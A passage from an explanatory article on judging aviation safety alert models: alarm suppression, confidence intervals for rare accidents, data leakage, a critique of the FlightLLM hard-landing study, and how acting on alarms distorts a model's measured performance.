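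The Guam case also matters to any office that mutes flags. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend suppression that works like a snooze button, so that the alert returns if the situation lasts too long or becomes more urgent. They also want facilities to identify where nuisance alerts are common and suppress them there. The NTSB had asked the FAA to make its suppression areas smaller. The two positions are compatible if each suppression is narrow. An office could mute one type of flag on one route, with a named owner, a written reason and an expiry date. At Guam the suppression covered almost everything, nobody documented the agreement behind it, and the temporary measure lasted until the crash.

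Interruption matters much less in a safety office. An analyst can usually finish another task before reading a list of flights, whereas a conflict alert can flash or sound while a controller is talking to a pilot. Among controllers who had not already responded, the median delay between a conflict alert and their first instruction was 88 seconds. A delay of that length would not matter to an analyst with several hours to complete a review.

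The reassuring result from Wickens and colleagues probably doesn't apply to analysts. Controllers can see a conflict for themselves, but an analyst may know nothing about a flight until the model flags it. In that respect, analysts are more like the students in the laboratory, and false alarms may affect them more than controllers.

Analysts also get much less feedback than controllers, who usually learn within minutes whether two aircraft would have come too close. An analyst using the imaginary accident model could work for more than a year without seeing an accident on a flagged flight. If a review prevents an accident, the flight will be uneventful and the alarm will be recorded as false.

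One remedy is to judge flags by an event more common than an accident. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite a review of car collision warnings which argued that designers should redefine the dangerous event so that more of the alarms are valid, for example by using loss of separation instead of collision. A safety office could similarly count a flag as useful if reviewers find an unstable approach, a maintenance fault or some other problem worth correcting. Reviewers would then see regular results from their work, though a precursor may not track accident risk.

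The office can also test its reviewers by adding past flights with known problems to the list, without identifying them, and recording what share the reviewers catch. If that share falls as the list gets longer, the office can account for the drop when setting the threshold.

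## Testing a model when there are few accidents to test it on

A test with millions of flights can still leave a model's recall very uncertain, because only the accidents count towards recall. Suppose a model flags nine of the ten accidents in a test. Its measured recall is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 60 to 98 percent, no matter how many uneventful flights the test includes.

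This is a Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin B. Wilson. For any true recall *p*, chance typically moves the measured recall in a test with *n* accidents by √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), the standard error. The interval contains every *p* that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured recall. If the true recall were 60 percent, for example, the standard error with ten accidents would be 15.5 points, so a result of 90 percent would be just within reach. Solving for the two ends gives

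[hits + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(hits × misses ÷ *n* + 0.96)] ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

With nine hits and one miss, Wilson's interval for recall is (10.92 ± 2.67) ÷ 13.84, or 60 to 98 percent. The simpler textbook formula, which takes the standard error from the measured recall, gives 71 to 109 percent. For a model that caught all ten accidents, the textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, while Wilson's runs from 72 to 100 percent.

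The table shows how slowly the interval narrows. The last column is for an airline with 300,000 flights a year, which would average about 0.4 accidents a year at IATA's 2025 rate of 1.32 per million flights.

| Accidents in the test | Flagged | 95% interval for recall | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60–98% | 25 years |
| 50 | 45 | 79–96% | 126 years |
| 100 | 90 | 83–94% | 250 years |
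| 500 | 450 | 87–92% | 1,260 years |

A safer airline would need even longer to record 50 accidents. Carriers on the register of IATA's operational safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, and at that rate an airline of this size would need about 170 years. The world's airlines together averaged 48 accidents a year over the past decade. Pooling their data would help a great deal, but the developer would need comparable flight data from dozens of airlines, and the older accidents would involve aircraft and procedures no longer in use.

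A test with few accidents also does not reliably show which of two models is better. Suppose model A flags nine of ten accidents, and model B flags seven of those nine and misses the tenth. Only the two accidents on which they disagree help to rank them, and if the models were equally good, both disagreements would favour the same model half the time. Even if every disagreement favoured the same model, it would take six disagreements to reach the usual standard of statistical significance.

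### The rule of three for false alarms

The false-alarm rate is measured on uneventful flights, which are plentiful, so an ordinary rate is easy to measure precisely. If a model raises 100 false alarms in 10,000 uneventful flights, its rate is probably between 0.8 and 1.2 percent.

Very low rates are harder to establish, even if the model raises no false alarms at all. With a true rate of *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* flights is about e^(−*n* × *r*), which drops to 5 percent when *n* × *r* is 3. A test with no false alarms in *n* uneventful flights therefore supports, with 95 percent confidence, a rate no higher than

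3 ÷ *n*

This is called the rule of three. For half of a model's alarms to be right, its false-alarm rate can be no higher than 1.2 in a million. Showing that the model meets this limit would take 3 ÷ 0.0000012, or 2.5 million, flights without a false alarm. The airline above would need more than eight years to fly them, and a single false alarm would raise the requirement to about 4 million flights.

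The rule also assumes that false alarms occur independently. One faulty sensor could set off an alarm on every flight an aircraft makes for a week, so 2.5 million flights by a small fleet are weaker evidence than the same number spread over many aircraft.

### Ways a test flatters a model

Confidence intervals account only for chance. They can't correct for leakage, which occurs when a model gets information in training or testing that it wouldn't have in actual use.

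| Fault | Check |
|---|---|
| The same aircraft, crew or event is in both the training and the test data | Put all of its records on one side, and compare the score with that of a random split |
| The training data are later than the test data | Train on earlier years and test on later ones |
| The developer chose the threshold on the test set | Set the threshold on separate flights, then run the test once |
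| Several reports describe one event | Match reports by date, place and aircraft, search for near-identical text, and keep each group on one side |
| An input is an average that includes test outcomes | Recalculate the average from the training data alone |

A drone-detection study shows how much a model's score can rise when segments of the same recording appear in both the training and test data. In *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, Shulman (2026) used a public set of radio recordings to test whether a model could tell two types of drone apart. The set has only four recordings of each type, which researchers cut into many short segments. When Shulman split the segments at random, the F1 score, averaged over both types, was 0.74. When Shulman tested the model on whole recordings it had not been trained on, the score fell to 0.46, no better than guessing. The model had learned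 to recognise the recordings, each of which has its own background interference, instead of the drones.

Shulman also simulated data in which no model could be more than about 65 percent accurate on a new recording. When background differences between recordings were strong, a random split gave 100 percent accuracy, and holding out whole recordings gave about 50 percent.

Flight data have a similar structure, since one aircraft makes thousands of flights and a developer can cut each flight into many short windows. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, treats it as a warning sign if the inputs can predict a record's identity. An aviation developer could test for this by trying to predict the aircraft's registration from the model's inputs, and a random split is unsafe if that works.

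Repeating a random split won't expose the second fault in the table. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compared two families of models that predict a Canadian Coast Guard ship's fuel use. Ten random splits gave almost identical results. When the test period came after the training period, the models built from many decision trees did much worse than in training, and the ranking of the two families reversed.

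Choosing the threshold on the test set does the most harm when there are few accidents. Suppose a developer lowers the threshold until the model catches nine of the ten accidents in the test set. The threshold then equals the second-lowest of the ten accidents' scores, and on average 2 in 11 new accidents will score below it. The developer reports a recall of 90 percent but should expect about 82 percent on new accidents.

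In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), Ankit Sharma measured the effect of duplicates by copying a fifth of the test records into the training data. Across eight datasets, this raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.015 on average, and by 0.026 for random forests. The effect would probably be larger on difficult problems. Several of the datasets were so easy that the area was already 0.98 or more without duplicates, and the largest rise, 0.048, came on one of the hardest.

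Duplicates are common in safety records. *The record is part of the task* (Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) uses 89,194 reports from NASA's voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System, of which 7,637 include a second reporter's account. NASA's analysts had already merged those accounts into single records. A developer who collects reports from several sources has to merge accounts of the same event first.

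Averages can also leak test outcomes to a model, though less obviously. Developers often replace a category, such as an airport, with its past event rate. Most airports have had no accidents or only one, so if the average covers the test period, a rate above zero may reveal an accident in the test data. Ankit Sharma tested this with made-up categories that had no connection to the outcome. They raised the ROC area by 0.059 when each had about two records, but by only 0.006 when each had 50.

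Giving a model information that would not be available when the prediction is needed can raise its test score more than changing the model does. Ihshaish and colleagues trained models to predict which parts a GE Aerospace workshop would replace in cockpit displays, using three texts about the same repairs. The average F1 was 0.33 with the customer's complaint, 0.78 with the technician's diagnosis and 0.91 with the description of the finished repair. Changing the model raised F1 by at most 0.09. All three scores may be correct, but only the 0.33 is relevant to someone who must order parts before the display reaches the workshop.

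These faults are common even in good research. Arp and colleagues checked 30 computer security papers for ten pitfalls, including most of those above, and found at least three in every paper.

### A hard-landing study worked through

Studies of flight data usually predict precursors to accidents. *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies hard landings, defined as landings with a vertical acceleration of at least 1.5 g at touchdown. There were 282 in 37,929 Airbus A320 flights, or about one in 134. The paper's system, FlightLLM, describes the last 30 seconds of a flight in words and gives the description to a large language model, along with a conventional model's prediction and two similar past landings. The language model classifies the landing and explains its answer.

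Xu and colleagues kept all 282 hard landings but only 422 of the 37,647 normal ones. The percentages they report fit a test set of 141 flights, 56 of them hard landings. The table gives the counts for the DeepSeek version of FlightLLM and two of the neural networks they compared it with. The last column recalculates precision using the real share of hard landings.

| Model | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision in the test | Precision on all flights |
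|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FlightLLM (DeepSeek)** | 36 | 20 | 6 | 64% | 7% | 86% | 6% |
| **SDTAN** | 44 | 12 | 16 | 79% | 19% | 73% | 3% |
| **CNN** | 47 | 9 | 23 | 84% | 27% | 67% | 2% |

FlightLLM's accuracy was 81.6 percent, compared with 60.3 percent for always predicting the more common outcome, so it had learned something. Xu and colleagues call its predicted hard landings "highly credible" because its precision was 86 percent, but the predictions would be that reliable only if two landings in five were hard. On all 37,929 flights, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give about 181 correctly predicted hard landings and 2,660 false alarms.

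The test is also too small to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. Six false alarms among 85 normal landings give an interval of 3 to 15 percent, so precision on all flights could be anywhere from about 3 to 13 percent. Xu and colleagues explain that running a language model on every normal flight would take a lot of computing and add little to their main aim of explaining hard landings. That is a fair reason for a study of explanations, but if the aim were to study alarms, testing on a fifth of the normal flights, about 7,500, would have been enough to estimate a 7 percent rate to within about 0.6 percentage points.

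The random forest's weaker scores are consistent with a test set containing 62 hard landings, not 56, so Xu and colleagues may not have tested it on the same flights as FlightLLM. They also chose some inputs by testing which were statistically related to hard landings, but don't say whether they excluded the test flights from that step. When Ankit Sharma deliberately included test records in a similar step, the area under the ROC curve rose by 0.019 on average.

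FlightLLM can't warn a crew of a hard landing in time, because its inputs include the aircraft's speed and pitch at touchdown. A model used for cockpit warnings would have to predict the hard landing early enough for the pilots to abandon it. That model would have less information, so its recall would probably be lower. FlightLLM may still be useful in training, where an instructor wants to know why a landing was hard.

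### From precursors to accidents

A model that predicts hard landings well may still predict few accidents. Flight Safety Foundation's *Stabilized Approach and Flare Are Keys to Avoiding Hard Landings* (2004) counts 385 accidents to large Western-built commercial jets from 1993 to 2002. Hard landings were the most common type, but they accounted for only 54 of the accidents, or 14 percent. A model that predicted only hard landings, even perfectly, would miss the other 331 accidents, including 33 in which crews flew a controllable aircraft into terrain. According to the foundation, hard landings were also typically not fatal.

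The definition of the precursor also matters. The hard landings that NLR linked to veer-offs, with a lift of about 600, made up only 0.02 percent of all landings. Under the 1.5 g definition, 0.74 percent of landings were hard, which is 37 times as many. Most of these must be milder than the ones NLR counted, so the same lift can't apply to them. Even if a 1.5 g landing preceded every airline accident, only about one in 5,600 such landings would end in an accident.

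More serious precursors are closer to accidents but leave fewer cases to learn from. 50skyshades' *Hazardous airliner landings are rare, data show, but pilot reporting lags*, an undated news item, describes data that Honeywell collected from more than 20 million flights. On just over 200 approaches, a cockpit system gave an emergency warning of an imminent collision with the ground or an obstacle, but none of these approaches ended in a crash. By the rule of three, the chance of a crash after such a warning could still be as high as 1.5 percent. It would presumably be higher without the warning, since some pilots pulled up at the last moment.

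Pilots didn't report most of those approaches. A developer who took the labels from pilot reports would therefore count many dangerous approaches as uneventful, and any alarms on them as false.

Good recall on precursors can also hide poor recall on the ones that lead to accidents. Take 1,000 imaginary precursors, of which 950 are mild and end in an accident once in 10,000 times, while 50 are severe and do so once in 100. A model catches 893 of the mild ones and 5 of the severe ones:

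| Precursors | Number | Caught | Accidents expected | Expected accidents caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 950 | 893 | 0.095 | 0.089 |
| Severe | 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| **All** | 1,000 | 898 | 0.595 | 0.139 |

The model's recall is 90 percent for precursors but 23 percent for the accidents that follow them. If half of all accidents happen without this precursor and the model misses those, its recall for all accidents is about 12 percent.

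A developer can look for this problem by reporting recall separately for each level of severity and by running the finished model on recorded data from any available real accidents. Ten accidents would give a wide confidence interval for recall, but if the model flagged only two of them, its true recall would very probably be below 51 percent, however well it did on precursors.

### Warnings that work

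Once people act on a model's alarms, they change the outcomes used to judge it. If they prevent an accident, the alarm counts as a false alarm because no accident happened.

The imaginary accident model flags 46 of the world's 51 accidents in a year. Suppose airlines act on every alarm and prevent half of the flagged accidents. That leaves 23 hits and 5 misses, so measured recall falls from 90 to 82 percent and precision halves. If the airlines prevented all 46, only the 5 misses would remain, and measured recall would be zero even though the alarms had helped prevent most of the year's accidents.

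Medical researchers describe such a model as a victim of its own success. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors treat the patients it flags, which keeps their blood pressure from dropping, so the model seems to overestimate the risk. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* reports simulations of this effect with a published hospital model. As treatment after an alarm became more frequent and more effective, the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves fell significantly, although the model hadn't changed. A hospital that relied on those figures might abandon a good model. Retraining on the new outcomes could be worse, because the model would learn that the warning signs are harmless.

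One remedy is to run the model silently before anyone uses it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how a British hospital trust did this with software that looks for signs of lung cancer. Doctors couldn't see the software's results, so it didn't affect care, and researchers reviewed the results afterwards. Silent running gives an airline a good measure of the false-alarm rate on live data. It can't measure recall well, because an airline with 300,000 flights a year has a 67 percent chance of no accidents in a given year. *AI as an intervention* suggests using silent trials to measure a nearer outcome correlated with the one of interest. In aviation that would be a precursor, which has the weaknesses already described.

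Silent running also means withholding warnings that might be right. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that this complicates both informed consent and clinical equipoise, the principle that a trial is fair only while experts are unsure which option is better. The same airline would withhold about 3,000 of the imaginary model's alarms in a year. If the model is as good as its test suggests and acting on alarms prevents half of the flagged accidents, there is about a one in six chance that withholding the alarms would allow an accident they could have prevented. If the model is useless, withholding them does no harm. Uncertainty about whether the model works can justify a short silent trial, but the justification weakens as evidence for the model builds up.

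An airline can reduce the ethical problem by replaying recorded flights from before the model existed, since those warnings come too late for anyone to act on. The live trial then only needs to be long enough to find problems with live data, such as late or missing readings. Someone outside the trial should also have the authority to disclose an alarm that points to a specific danger, such as a defect in an aircraft that is about to fly. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI in use, reports that methods for silent trials vary and lack formal guidance, so a buyer should ask who could see the alarms and for how long.

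A second remedy is to count an alarm as a hit if reviewers find a real fault, whether or not an accident follows. No one has to withhold a warning to test the model this way. The reviewers also need to examine some unflagged flights so that they can count the misses. They must not know which flights were flagged, because they may find faults on those flights simply by expecting to.

The sample of unflagged flights has to be large. Suppose reviewers find hazards on 600 of 3,000 flagged flights, and on 2 of 1,000 flights drawn at random from the other 297,000. Scaling the 2 up to all 297,000 gives about 594 missed hazards and a recall of 50 percent. But the interval for 2 in 1,000 runs from 0.05 to 0.73 percent, so recall could be anywhere from 22 to 79 percent.

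The airline could also introduce the model in stages, starting at a few randomly chosen bases, and compare them with the bases still waiting. This tests whether the alarms and the responses to them together reduce the number of events. Withholding the warnings is easier to defend if the airline couldn't train everyone at once anyway. Accidents are much too rare for this comparison, but precursors may be common enough. If hard landings were as frequent as in Xu's data, an airline with 300,000 flights a year would have about 1,115 in each half of its network. The two halves would seldom differ by more than about 90 by chance, so a 10 percent reduction would probably be detectable within a year. Whether accidents also fell would still depend on how closely they are linked to hard landings.
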